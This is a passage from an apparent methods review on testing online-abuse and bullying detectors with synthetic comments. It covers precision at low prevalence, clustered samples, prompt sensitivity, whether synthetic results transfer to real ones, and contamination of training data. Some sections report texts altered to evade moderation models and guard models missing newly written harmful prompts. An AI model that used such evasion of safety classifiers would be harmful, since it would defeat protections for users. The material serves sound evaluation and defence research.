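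Published platform figures are lower still. In its *Transparency Report* (2026), Snap put harassment and bullying at 0.00097% of Snap and Story views on Snapchat from July to December 2025. Meta's figure for Facebook in the first quarter of 2025 was 0.07–0.08% of views. In its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta reported a rise, which it attributed largely to changes in how its reviewers label samples. Meta did not report a notable change in bullying between then and mid-2026.

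| Prevalence | Where it comes from | Precision | Wrong flags for each right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Balanced test set | 94.7% | 0.06 |
| 1% | Example | 15.4% | 5.5 |
| 0.5% | Example | 8.3% | 11 |
| 0.075% | Facebook, early 2025, share of views | 1.3% | 74 |
| 0.00097% | Snapchat, late 2025, share of views | 0.02% | about 5,700 |

The last two rows are only rough guides, because both companies count views, not comments. A comment that 1,000 people see counts 1,000 times, and one removed before anyone sees it doesn't count at all. A detector that checks comments before they appear would have more abuse to check than these figures suggest. Meta also leaves out bullying that takes a deeper understanding of context to recognise, according to the bullying page of its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*. That probably omits much of what a synthetic test tries to cover, such as polite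 exclusion.

The share of abusive comments can be much higher. In the early collection of tweets, where about 4% contained harassment, the same detector would have a precision of about 44%. News reports often give the number of abusive comments without the total. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that bullying and harassment of lawmakers rose from 15,700 comments to 39,900 after Meta loosened its enforcement. To get the prevalence, a tester would need to divide each count by the total number of comments in its sample.

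Prevalence also depends on what the detector is used for. Snap received 4.5 million reports of harassment and bullying in the half-year and took action about 622,000 times, about once for every seven reports. If about 14% of the reported material is abusive, a detector that only sorts reports would have a precision of 74%. The real figure would probably be lower, since harmless posts that people report tend to look more abusive than other harmless posts.

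At low prevalence, a lower false positive rate helps precision far more than a higher recall. If 1% of comments are abusive and the false positive rate is 5%, raising recall from 0.90 to 1.00 increases precision from 15.4% to 16.8%. Keeping recall at 0.90 and cutting the false positive rate to 2% increases precision to 31.3%. Meta reports in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) that about 91% of its removals on Facebook were correct. A single detector for bullying, with 0.075% prevalence and a recall of 0.90, could reach that precision only by flagging no more than about one in 15,000 harmless items. Meta's figure covers all its policies, and the company also relies on user reports and, for some removals, several layers of review.

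The false positive rate in the formula should be measured on ordinary replies. A rate measured on close harmless counterparts is much too high, because few harmless comments on a real platform resemble abuse that closely. The formula also assumes that the detector behaves the same whatever the mix of comments, which may not hold for a language model that reads many comments in one prompt. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) varied the harmful share of such lists from 5% to 50% to imitate different levels of prevalence. Anyone who plans to batch comments should test with batches that are mostly harmless.

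### Replies under the same post

Replies to the same post share a topic and often a joke, so a detector that misses one jibe about a poster's flat bread will probably miss the next. A tester therefore learns less from ten replies to one post than from ten replies to ten different posts.

Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of replies per post and ρ is the within-post correlation, which is 0 if the detector's mistakes under a post are unrelated and 1 if it gets all the replies under a post right or all of them wrong. The effective sample is the number of replies divided by the design effect, which is how many unrelated replies would be equally informative.

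If a test set has 50 posts with 10 abusive replies each and a within-post correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 500 replies give about as much precision as 179 independent ones. The 95% margin of error on a recall of 0.90 is then 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 179), or about ±4.4 percentage points. A tester who ignored the clustering would report ±2.6 points.

| Posts | Abusive replies per post | Total replies | Effective sample | Margin on a recall of 0.90 |
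|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 179 | ±4.4 points |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 208 | ±4.1 points |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 278 | ±3.5 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 357 | ±3.1 points |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 500 | ±2.6 points |

Doubling the replies under the same 50 posts barely narrows the margin of error. Spreading the original 500 replies over 100 posts narrows it more and needs no extra replies. With 50 posts and this correlation, the margin stays above about ±3.7 points however many replies are added.

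The 0.2 correlation is an assumption, and the real value depends on the detector and the posts. A bootstrap is easier than the formula. The tester draws 50 posts at random from the 50, allowing repeats, takes all the replies under each, recalculates recall, and repeats this about 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the margin. Hu used 2,000 draws but drew individual texts, which would give margins that are too narrow for replies grouped under posts.

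Messages cluster by starting situation as well as by post. Each of SynBullying's four starting situations supplies about 3,000 messages. If the correlation between messages from the same situation were only 0.02, the whole set would provide about as much information as 200 independent messages.

Comparing two detectors on the same replies is more precise than these margins suggest, because a hard post lowers both scores. The tester can bootstrap the difference between the two scores. Ranking detectors that perform very differently takes even fewer texts, and Hu's ranking was already stable with about 100 texts per dataset.

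### How far the prompt moves the verdict

A language model's output depends partly on how the tester phrases the instruction. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports how much different parts of a prompt changed the probability of hate speech that models assigned to a set of texts. Rephrasing the instruction changed it by a standard deviation of 0.22 for Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, and by 0.06 to 0.10 for the others. Personas, political leanings and added context each changed it by 0.02 to 0.14.

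If the threshold is 0.5, a shift of 0.10 matters little for a reply that scores 0.95. But if a reply averages 0.55 and its scores are normally distributed across phrasings with a standard deviation of 0.10, about three phrasings in ten would leave it unflagged. A bullying test includes borderline replies on purpose, so wording probably affects its results more than those of a test of obvious insults.

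Changing the definition of abuse in the prompt often changes a model's verdicts less than it should. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judge models and found that they mostly kept applying their default standard for what is unsafe when the prompt gave a different one. When Chance and Chang added explicit definitions of hostile and reclaimed slurs to their prompts, the models' explanations changed more than their decisions. The general models they tested, such as GPT-4o, date from 2024.

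Newer models have trouble with this too. Zhang, Peng and Loftin had models judge the same texts under two rules, one against hostile intent and one against practical instructions for causing harm. Asking how to get away with murder breaks the first rule but not the second, because the question contains no instructions. On chatbot conversations where the rules called for opposite verdicts, GPT-5.2 got both right 17% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 7%. On news comments, the figures were 29% and 25%. In a check of 200 texts, the GPT-4.1-based labels matched the majority of five human annotators 84% of the time for intent and 98% for instructions.

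A tester who pastes a platform's bullying policy into the prompt can't assume that the model is applying it. One way to check is to run the same replies under two policies that classify some of them differently, such as one that bans all mockery and one that allows teasing between friends. If the model gives the same verdict under both policies on a reply that teases a friend for eating half the loaf every week, it is probably using its own standard.

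### What to put in the report

A single score for the whole set hides most of what a reader needs. Here are invented results for 300 matched pairs:

| Type | Abusive replies flagged | Harmless counterparts flagged | Pairs with both verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment (100 pairs) | 88 | 20 | 70 |
| Trolling (100 pairs) | 61 | 15 | 50 |
| Flaming (100 pairs) | 97 | 46 | 52 |
| All (300 pairs) | 246 | 81 | 172 |

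Overall recall is 82%, but recall on trolling is weak. The detector seems strongest on flaming, but the next column shows that it also flags almost half the people who quote an insult to condemn it. The last column is the hardest to inflate, since a detector that flags everything gets no pairs right. Each row needs its own margin of error. Even if the 100 replies were unrelated, a recall of 0.90 would have a margin of about ±6 points.

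Breaking results down by speaker or target can also show problems. Chance and Chang found that all the systems they tested did worst on slurs that Black communities have reclaimed.

The report should also give the exact prompt, the full name and version of the model, the date of the test, and whether the detector received the parent post. A name such as "GPT-4o" covers several versions. Yue and Vance include a table that lists the model, prompt and comments used for each set of labels, and how they converted the answers into flags. Their main prompt offers four options, from "very toxic" to "not toxic", with "hard to say" in between, and the false positive rate depends on which of these count as a flag. The tester also needs a rule for scoring refusals and unreadable answers. Hu's models produced only two unreadable answers in 8,388, but a model that refuses to discuss abuse could produce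 many more.

Repeating a test shows how much of its result is due to chance. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, though a tester can often switch this off. Hu had five models always take the most likely answer, ran the test three times, and found that the standard deviation of the error rates was at most 1.2 points. When answers are this stable, repeating one prompt adds little information, and it is more useful to write several phrasings of the instruction in advance and report the results for all of them. Testers who want to pick the best phrasing or threshold should do so on replies under a separate group of posts, because picking it on the test set makes the final score too high.

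## Whether results on synthetic comments hold for real ones

The most direct check is to run one detector on both kinds of text. Kazemi and colleagues did this with SynBullying, their synthetic group chats. They trained a classifier only on the WhatsApp role-play by Italian schoolchildren, then tested it on each generator's messages. The classifier was based on BERT, a small 2018 language model that researchers often adapt for such work. They averaged the scores over at least ten training runs, each from a different random starting point.

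| Test messages | Share harmful | Accuracy | F1 | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human role-play | 30.3% | 80.7% | 0.682 | 0.465 |
| GPT-4o | 34.5% | 68.4% | 0.379 | 0.513 |
| Llama 3.3 | 38.6% | 71.5% | 0.617 | 0.557 |
| Grok-2 | 53.6% | 74.8% | 0.757 | 0.698 |

The same classifier seems to detect bullying better when tested only on Grok-2's messages than when tested on the role-play. When tested only on GPT-4o's messages, it seems to do worse than a program that flags every message.

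The last column explains part of the spread. A detector that flags every message has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of harmful messages, p, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p). More than half of Grok-2's messages are harmful, so this detector scores 0.698 on them, and the classifier beats it by only 0.06. In the role-play, the classifier's lead is 0.22.

Recall and the false positive rate don't depend on the harmful share in this way, and the published figures are enough to estimate them. F1 equals 2TP / (2TP + errors), where TP is the share of all messages correctly flagged as harmful and errors is the share misclassified. For Grok-2, errors are 25.2%, so TP is about 39.3%. Since 53.6% of messages are harmful, recall is about 0.73. These figures are approximate because the published scores are averages over several runs.

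| Test messages | Recall | False positive rate | F1 if 34.5% of messages were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role-play | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Grok-2 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.67 |

When the datasets have equal shares of harmful messages, the classifier no longer does better on Grok-2's text than on the children's. It still does much worse on GPT-4o's text, where it catches little more than a quarter of the messages that count as harmful, presumably because GPT-4o's bullies hardly ever swear.

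Some of the remaining gaps come from the labels, because people labelled the role-play and GPT-4o labelled the synthetic messages. On the role-play, a detector that matched the experts perfectly would score only 0.75 against GPT-4o's labels, so Llama 3.3's shortfall of 0.10 may have little to do with its text. The shortfall on GPT-4o's messages is probably too large to come from the labels alone.

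Kazemi and colleagues recommend Grok-2's text for worst-case testing and GPT-4o's for finding blind spots. The second recommendation fits the figures better. The classifier catches most of Grok-2's crude insults, so Grok-2's text is a weak test of what a detector misses. It may be more useful for testing false alarms, since the classifier flagged almost a quarter of Grok-2's harmless messages.

*Synthetic vs. Gold* (Kazemi, Natarajan Kalaivendan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by much of the same team, had more encouraging results on moving between synthetic and human text. Its classifiers reached 75.8% accuracy when trained on synthetic data, against 81.5% with human data. That gap may matter more than its size suggests, because flagging nothing would already give about 70% accuracy if 30% of the test messages were harmful, as in the role-play. Classifiers trained on the SynBullying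 chats did worse, with accuracies between 53.7% and 71.9%.

### Trolling that detectors miss

Synthetic abuse can be harder to detect than human abuse. Lee and colleagues ran four detectors on their synthetic, persona-based trolling comments and on ELF22 and ELF-HP, two sets of trolling comments written by people. The synthetic comments use the same six trolling strategies as ELF-HP, which makes the comparison fairer than most. The table gives the percentage of comments each detector flagged.

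| Detector | ELF22 | ELF-HP | Written by GPT-4o | Written by Llama 3.1 | Written by DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | 15.1 | 21.6 | 5.7 | 10.5 | 6.2 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 12.1 | 13.9 | 10.2 | 11.9 | 10.1 |
| OpenAI moderation | 25.9 | 30.6 | 18.3 | 26.0 | 15.0 |
| Perspective | 44.0 | 48.6 | 19.9 | 24.2 | 16.2 |
| Average | 24.2 | 28.7 | 13.5 | 18.2 | 11.9 |

These rates are low even though Lee and colleagues set a lenient threshold of 0.2 rather than the usual 0.5.

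Some comments labeled as trolling may be harmless, but this can't explain much of the detectors' low recall. If 5% of the comments were harmless and the detectors flagged none of those, the true recall would be 14.2% instead of 13.5%. The check by Lee and colleagues on 100 comments also gives the labels some support. Its five readers were right 88.8% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.70, but the check was easy and covered only GPT-4o's comments.

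The definition of harm matters more. Lee and colleagues counted as harmful anything that undermines people's safety, dignity or ability to take part in good faith, including misleading others and repeatedly changing the subject. One of their ten types of trolling is posting plot spoilers. The OpenAI categories they used cover sexual content, harassment, hate and violence, so a detector that doesn't flag spoilers is working as intended.

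Two general language models, given the broad definition along with the thread, judged the same comments very differently from the four detectors. GPT-4o, which had written the comments, labelled 95.8% of them harmful, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled 98.5% harmful. The detectors had also received the thread's title and opening post, so missing context is not the main difference. Models that lean towards "harmful" would also produce such high figures, but the gap between 13.5% and 96% is very wide.

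The detectors' age is a weaker explanation for their misses than their narrow categories. The two Llama Guard versions are long out of date and Perspective is about to close, but the two judges were also models from 2024. A newer detector with the same categories would probably still miss spoilers and changes of subject.

The definition can explain why all the scores are low, but not why synthetic trolling scored lower than ELF-HP, which uses the same strategies. Subtler wording seems the best explanation for that gap. Perspective, which is highly sensitive to hostile words, accounts for about half of the difference between GPT-4o's comments and the two human sets. Its detection rate was 24 to 29 points lower on GPT-4o's comments than on the human sets, while Llama Guard 2's was only 2 to 4 points lower. Llama 3.1's comments were easier to detect than GPT-4o's, which also suggests that detection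 depends on how politely the generator writes.

These detectors have trouble catching trolling, whether it is synthetic or real. On five older hate speech collections, the same four detectors caught between 69% and 94% on average. Reporting 13.5% as their recall on "online abuse" would confuse trolling with abuse in general.

### Hate that detectors catch easily

Hate speech detectors often score higher on synthetic text than on real text. Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer AI Moderation*, tested OpenAI's moderation model and Llama Guard on GPT-HateCheck, a set of short hate speech tests that GPT-3.5 wrote. The two models' macro F1 scores (the mean of the F1 scores for finding abusive texts and for finding harmless ones) averaged 0.92. On a collection that the researchers merged from ten human-labelled datasets, the models scored 0.77 and 0.74.

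| Test set | Source of the texts | OpenAI moderation | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | People, mostly with templates | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Ten merged datasets | People | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| OLID | Tweets | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| TweetEval, hate | Tweets | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| OffLang | Synthetic | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Machlovi and colleagues conclude that moderation models do well on synthetic text and fail on real language. Their results make this doubtful, because OffLang is also synthetic, and the two detectors' average on it was lower than on any human set in the table above. The gap between the two synthetic sets (0.92 on GPT-HateCheck and 0.56 on OffLang) is larger than that between GPT-HateCheck and the merged human data. OffLang collects implicit offence, while each GPT-HateCheck message shows one clearly defined behaviour and has passed a filter that removes unclear cases.

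The human data also has unreliable labels. To merge ten datasets, Machlovi and colleagues relabeled every original category as "safe" or "unsafe". One dataset had sorted tweets about protests by whether force was involved, so a tweet reporting that police fired tear gas while a crowd shouted "peace" became "unsafe". A remark about eating yellow snow as a child was also labeled "unsafe". Llama Guard classified both as safe, and both answers were counted as errors.

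The researchers' own detector, SafePhi, points to the same problem. They trained it on most of the merged collection, and it scored 0.89 on the rest but only 0.52 on OLID. It probably learned the merged collection's labels more than any general idea of abuse. After further training on a tenth of GPT-HateCheck, it matched the commercial systems on the other nine-tenths. This suggests that GPT-HateCheck has patterns that are easy to learn, but the experiment can't show whether the commercial systems had learned similar patterns in training.

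The HateBench reproduction gives a cleaner comparison because people labelled both the synthetic and the human-written texts. Becker and colleagues ran detectors on the original HateBench texts, which language models wrote, and on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus of human comments. The ranks in brackets cover the eight detectors with scores on both.

| Detector | F1 on generated text | F1 on human text |
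|---|---|---|
| TweetHate | 0.844 (1st) | 0.663 (1st) |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.838 (2nd) | 0.520 (6th) |
| Perspective | 0.819 (3rd) | 0.484 (7th) |
| LFTW | 0.818 (4th) | 0.549 (5th) |
| Detoxify, "unbiased" version | 0.811 (5th) | 0.593 (2nd) |
| Detoxify, original version | 0.802 (6th) | 0.581 (3rd) |
| HSBERT | 0.793 (7th) | 0.578 (4th) |
| BERT-HateXplain | 0.722 (8th) | 0.472 (8th) |

Every detector did much worse on human text. Some of the drop comes from the smaller share of hateful comments in the human corpus, which is about 26% as Machlovi and colleagues divided it, compared with about 46% of the generated texts. If OpenAI's model kept the same recall and false positive rate, that difference alone would lower its F1 from 0.84 to about 0.74. Its measured F1 was 0.52, so more than half of the drop has another cause.

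Becker and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised each detector's F1. For Perspective and OpenAI's model, F1 drops steeply on either side of the best threshold, while Detoxify scores about the same over a wide range. If the scores on human text came from thresholds tuned on generated text, that could help explain why scores fell much further for Perspective and OpenAI's model than for Detoxify. It can't be the whole explanation, because HSBERT and BERT-HateXplain are even more sensitive to the threshold and their scores fell less than those of Perspective and OpenAI's model. The original HateBench study also reported scores at least 0.1 higher on the human corpus for most detectors.

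### Whether the ranking carries over

A tester may not need the exact score if the better detector still ranks higher. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order through 0 for no relation to −1 for the reverse order. For the eight detectors in the HateBench table, it is only about 0.29. The best and worst detectors are the same on synthetic and real comments, but OpenAI's model and Detoxify swap order, so a buyer choosing between them would pick differently depending on the set. Eight detectors are too few for a precise correlation, but a value this low gives little reason to trust that rankings on synthetic comments hold for real ones.

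The ranking of the detectors also depends on which model generated the comments. OpenAI's moderation model was the best of the eight on GPT-3.5's texts, with an F1 of 0.941, and the worst on Baichuan2's, with 0.675. BERT-HateXplain was last overall but first on Baichuan2's texts. A test built from a single generator could therefore have ranked either detector first, depending on the generator chosen.

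The trolling results from Lee and colleagues are somewhat more encouraging. On both sets of human-written comments, Perspective caught the most, followed by OpenAI's model, Llama Guard 1 and Llama Guard 2. On the comments from each of the three generators, Perspective and OpenAI's model still caught more than the two Llama Guards, but Llama Guard 2 beat Llama Guard 1 every time, and OpenAI's model beat Perspective on Llama 3.1's comments. When Lee and colleagues generated more open abuse in the categories of CADD, a set of Reddit posts, the detectors ranked in the same order on all three generators' comments as on CADD itself.

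Rankings can also differ between two older collections. Llama Guard 1 came first of the four models on CONAN, a collection of hate speech, but third on a set of hateful Reddit comments. Some disagreement between results on synthetic and human-written comments is therefore normal, and a fair study would compare it with the disagreement between two human-written sets.

Most studies designed to compare results on synthetic and real data concern question answering. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) tested systems that look up documents before they answer. It reports that different search settings of one system ranked in much the same order on synthetic questions as on human ones, but different language models did not. One suggested cause is that the synthetic questions were simpler. Another is that GPT-4o wrote them and may have an advantage on text in its own style.

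*Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) also compared model rankings on synthetic and human tests. When GPT-4.1 mini had written questions that were too easy, the models were ranked in an odd order (rank correlation 0.753) because most scored about the same and small differences decided their places. *SHELF* (2026) describes a similar problem in work by Gill and colleagues, whose model-written versions of two reading tests met the annotation guidelines but were easier than the originals.

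Using a language model only to label real comments may distort test results less than using it to write the comments. Piot, Otero and colleagues (2025), whom Becker and colleagues cite, found that language models' hate-speech labels are not a substitute for human ones but can still rank detectors in the same order. Where testers can get real comments, this favours using them with model labels.

For bullying, rankings based on synthetic comments are safest for comparing settings of one detector, such as two prompts or two thresholds. Ranking different companies' detectors requires synthetic comments from at least several generators and, ideally, a small set of real comments as a check. The results above come from hate speech, trolling and reading tests, and a direct study of bullying could find better agreement between rankings on synthetic and real comments.

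### Results on real comments

Tests on real comments do not give a single correct score that synthetic tests should match. In *Moderating Harm*, Muminovic (2025) tested three general language models on 5,080 YouTube comments in English, Arabic and Indonesian, taken from four videos about gaming, lifestyle, food and music. Two people labelled each comment, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.83, and found 1,334 harmful. Each model got the same short instruction, which did not define bullying.

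| Model | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.841 | 0.038 | 0.887 | 0.863 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.875 | 0.095 | 0.767 | 0.818 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.720 | 0.022 | 0.920 | 0.808 |

These scores are far better than the BERT classifier's on any of the SynBullying sets except Grok-2's, but both the detectors and the texts differ. The models, which have all had successors since, had trouble with sarcasm, coded insults and slang that mixes languages. A synthetic set would need to include all of these.

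Muminovic's comments are real, but they come only from videos where more than 20% of a trial batch of comments were abusive, so abuse is much more common in the sample than on YouTube as a whole. If 1% of comments were abusive, GPT-4.1's precision would fall from 0.89 to about 0.18, assuming the same recall and false positive rate. The sample also lacks comments that YouTube had already removed, which may have included some of the worst.

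Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested newer models on posts from the social network Bluesky. They labelled 4,000 posts in four groups of 1,000 and gave all the models Bluesky's full policy. The first group was a random sample, the second had labels from Bluesky's own moderation service, and the third resembled the second but had no labels from that service. The fourth came from verified organisations such as news outlets, and neither the human labellers nor the models found anything unsafe in it. The table gives F1 for the other three groups.

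| | Random posts | Unlabelled lookalikes | Already moderated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share unsafe | 2.7% | 34.6% | 83.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Bluesky's service | 0.22 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Flagging everything | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.91 |

On moderated posts, all four models score 0.92, barely above the 0.91 that flagging every post would score. Their scores differ more on random posts, where GPT-5.6 falls behind because more than two-thirds of its flags were wrong. A synthetic set with mostly abusive replies would hide the same difference. Bluesky's own scores in the last two columns follow from how the groups were chosen, since its service had labelled every moderated post and none of the random ones.

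The differences on random posts are uncertain because only about 27 of the 1,000 posts were unsafe. Gemini 3.5's recall of 0.67, which has a margin of error of about ±18 percentage points, means it caught about 18 of them. Most of the categories also have nothing to do with bullying, since they cover things like nudity and graphic images.

Llama Guard scored 0.14 on the random posts, against 0.44 for the general model Meta built it from, and giving Llama Guard the whole policy did not close the gap. This supports one explanation for the low scores on synthetic trolling, which is that guard models stick to the categories they were trained on. But for the general models, detailed rules roughly halved the number of posts they flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%.

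*Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (Chou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, on categories closer to bullying. It used Bluesky posts that the platform's moderators had labelled rude, intolerant or threatening, along with random unlabelled posts. On rudeness, the models matched Bluesky's decisions for 84% to 91% of posts, about as often as pairs of human moderators agreed with each other (83% to 92%).

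On posts that all the human moderators agreed on, the models caught 95% to 98% of the rude ones and correctly passed 91% to 96% of the others. Keeping only unanimous posts removes the borderline cases, which raises the scores, just as filtering does in a synthetic set. Chou and colleagues also left out replies, so their results don't cover abuse that depends on a parent post. They had good reason to collect extra labelled posts, because only 26 of the 4.3 million posts in their first sample had the label "rude".

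Detecting violations of community rules is harder. The PluRule benchmark contains pairs of Reddit comments, one that broke a named rule of its subreddit and one that did not. Mazzoni and Failla list the published results for GPT-5.2, which chose the right outcome 54% to 58% of the time, depending on the settings and the amount of context. A program that always answered "no rule broken" would get 50%. With a high reasoning setting and only the comment as input, GPT-5.2 named the broken rule in 41% of the violations and cleared 69% of the acceptable comments. Many of the rules concern matters such as how to ask for help with a spreadsheet, so the benchmark tests local knowledge more than the ability to recognise abuse.

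Real moderation decisions are imperfect labels too. Annotators working with Majumdar and colleagues judged that 16% of the posts Bluesky had labelled were safe, and that 35% of similar posts without labels were unsafe.

### Weaknesses, versions and error rates

A synthetic test can support the claim that a detector has a particular weakness. If a detector flags nearly half the replies that quote an insult to condemn it, it has trouble with such replies, even if they are synthetic. The tester should still find a few real replies of the same kind and check whether the detector flags them too, because the synthetic ones may all share some odd feature.

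The claim also needs to state the threshold at which it holds. At the thresholds they chose, Becker and colleagues found that Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones. One text that detectors wrongly flagged says gay people are awesome. The problem did not appear in the original study's results, and Becker and colleagues attribute it to their own thresholds. It is real at those thresholds, but a platform that uses others may never encounter it.

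Comparing two versions of one detector is also reasonable, provided both versions get the same texts. Becker and colleagues compared OpenAI's older and newer moderation models on 120 hateful texts that software had altered to avoid detection. The share that got past the detector differed by about 0.05 on average and was usually lower for the newer model. Repeating the experiment on Perspective and TweetHate changed the results by only about 0.01, so the difference between versions was larger than the noise.

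Changing the texts would have spoiled that comparison. When Becker and colleagues drew a fresh 120 texts from the same collection, the share that evaded detection fell by about 0.06 on average, more than the difference between the two versions. The ranking of the altering methods by success hardly changed (rank correlation 0.92). Like any other test, a comparison of versions needs harmless counterparts.

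A synthetic test can't give a platform's error rate. The classifier in SynBullying had a recall of 0.28 or 0.73 depending on the generator, and the test can't show which is closer to the classifier's recall on a given platform. Averaging the two doesn't help, because real bullying is not an equal mix of comments like those GPT-4o and Grok-2 write.

Measuring the rate requires a large random sample of the platform's own comments. To estimate a recall of about 0.67 to within ±5 points, a tester needs about 340 abusive comments. If 2.7% of comments are abusive, as with unsafe posts on Bluesky, people would have to label about 12,600 comments to find them. Estimating precision takes much less labeling, because 200 comments chosen at random from those the detector flagged give a margin of about ±7 points.

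## Keeping the test comments out of training data

Even a large, carefully labelled test set gives a misleading score if the detector has already learned from it. Contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data, may make the detector score higher than it would on unfamiliar comments. The abusive text may also change how a model behaves, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

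### How test comments reach a model

Test comments can get into training data most directly through public downloads. Kazemi and colleagues put SynBullying on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, and Lee and colleagues put their persona-based comments on GitHub, which mainly hosts code. Anyone collecting training data can copy either set. Datasets like these usually include the labels with the comments, so a model trained on them can learn the correct labels too.

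Papers leak test comments in smaller amounts. Lee and colleagues print some of their synthetic comments in full, next to the thread and the trolling strategy behind each one. People then copy the examples into blog posts and slides, often without naming the source.

AI companies collect much of their training text with scrapers, programs that download web pages in bulk. A website can publish a list of pages that scrapers should skip, but the list is only a request and some scrapers ignore it.

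Testers also share comments with a company when they send them to a model on its servers. Becker and colleagues restrict access to their data, but they had GPT-5-mini label the texts and ran OpenAI's and Google's moderation services on them. OpenAI's servers therefore processed both the texts and the labels, though OpenAI may not have trained on them. A provider's terms determine whether it keeps prompts and trains on them. Those terms can change and may differ between a chat app and a paid API. Testers should check the terms on the day of the test or use detectors that run on their own machines.

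Finally, a team may deliberately train a detector on the test set. Kazemi and colleagues recommend SynBullying's Llama 3.3 conversations as extra training data. If one team follows that advice and another later tests its detector on SynBullying, the score will be too high. The second team may never find out, especially if the first merged SynBullying with nine other datasets.

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, sort leaks into five types, according to which safeguard fails to stop them:

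- In direct contamination, the test item itself is in the training data, possibly reworded or translated.
- In derivative contamination, the training data contains the source of the item. For example, a model may have read the Reddit threads that Lee and colleagues used, along with the real replies.
- In temporal contamination, the model's training data is newer than the event that settles the answer. This matters for forecasting questions and hardly at all for labels of abuse.
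- In distributional contamination, the items are new but follow a familiar pattern, such as a fresh sentence from one of HateCheck's templates.
- In acquired contamination, the model finds the answers during the test, for example by searching the web.

Keeping the test set private prevents only the direct type. To prevent the acquired type, a tester can turn off web search and read the logs of the run. Angulo and colleagues had two coders examine 41 documents, about half of them papers on evaluation and the rest releases from seven organisations. None of the documents addressed all five types. The coders often disagreed about individual entries, with a median kappa of 0.21, so the audit is a rough guide. Its most useful suggestion is that testers should be allowed to write "unknown" in a report. A tester usually can't find out what data a company's moderation model has been exposed to, and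 should say so.

### How much a leak raises the score

The effect of a leak is hard to measure because leaked items may also be easier or better known than the rest. Singh (2026) avoided this problem in *LeakScale* by leaking information deliberately. Each of 2,048 small programming tasks offered four possible answers, and the right one depended on a private fact that a model could not work out from the task. Singh trained two versions of each model, one on the facts for half the tasks and the other on the facts for the other half, so every task had a score from a version that had seen its fact and a score from one that had not.

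Without the fact, the models were right about 25% of the time, as expected from guessing among four answers. With it, they scored 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points higher, depending on the model and programming language. The gain was almost the same, 3.2 to 10.3 points, when Singh reworded the tasks, and still 2.8 to 5.6 points when the structure changed too. Rewording a leaked test comment therefore probably doesn't make it safe to reuse.

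Testers cannot use these gains to correct the scores of abuse detectors. Each fact appeared 64 times in the training data and nobody could have guessed it, whereas a detector that already catches 85% of abusive replies has less to gain from a leak. The amount of other training matters too. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers put benchmark questions into the training data four times each, and the effect on scores shrank as training continued.

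Guard models provide evidence closer to abuse detection. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten of them on 1,445 chatbot prompts. About 1,300 came from published collections, and Young wrote the other 145 for the study. Qwen3Guard 8B, the best model overall, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

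Part of this gap comes from the mix of prompts. Young's totals include about 500 harmless public prompts but only 10 harmless new ones. Most guard models easily recognize harmless prompts, which raises their accuracy on the public set. Young also gives each model's accuracy on all the harmful prompts and on all the harmless ones, which is enough to estimate recall on each set. The estimates are ranges because the published figures don't show how each model handled the 10 harmless new prompts.

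| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Estimated recall, public | Estimated recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

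Llama Guard 3's accuracy fell by 26 points, but it caught about the same share of harmful prompts in both sets, so almost all of the fall comes from the shortage of harmless prompts. But the three models with the best public scores got much worse at catching harmful prompts, losing roughly 30 to 60 points of recall.

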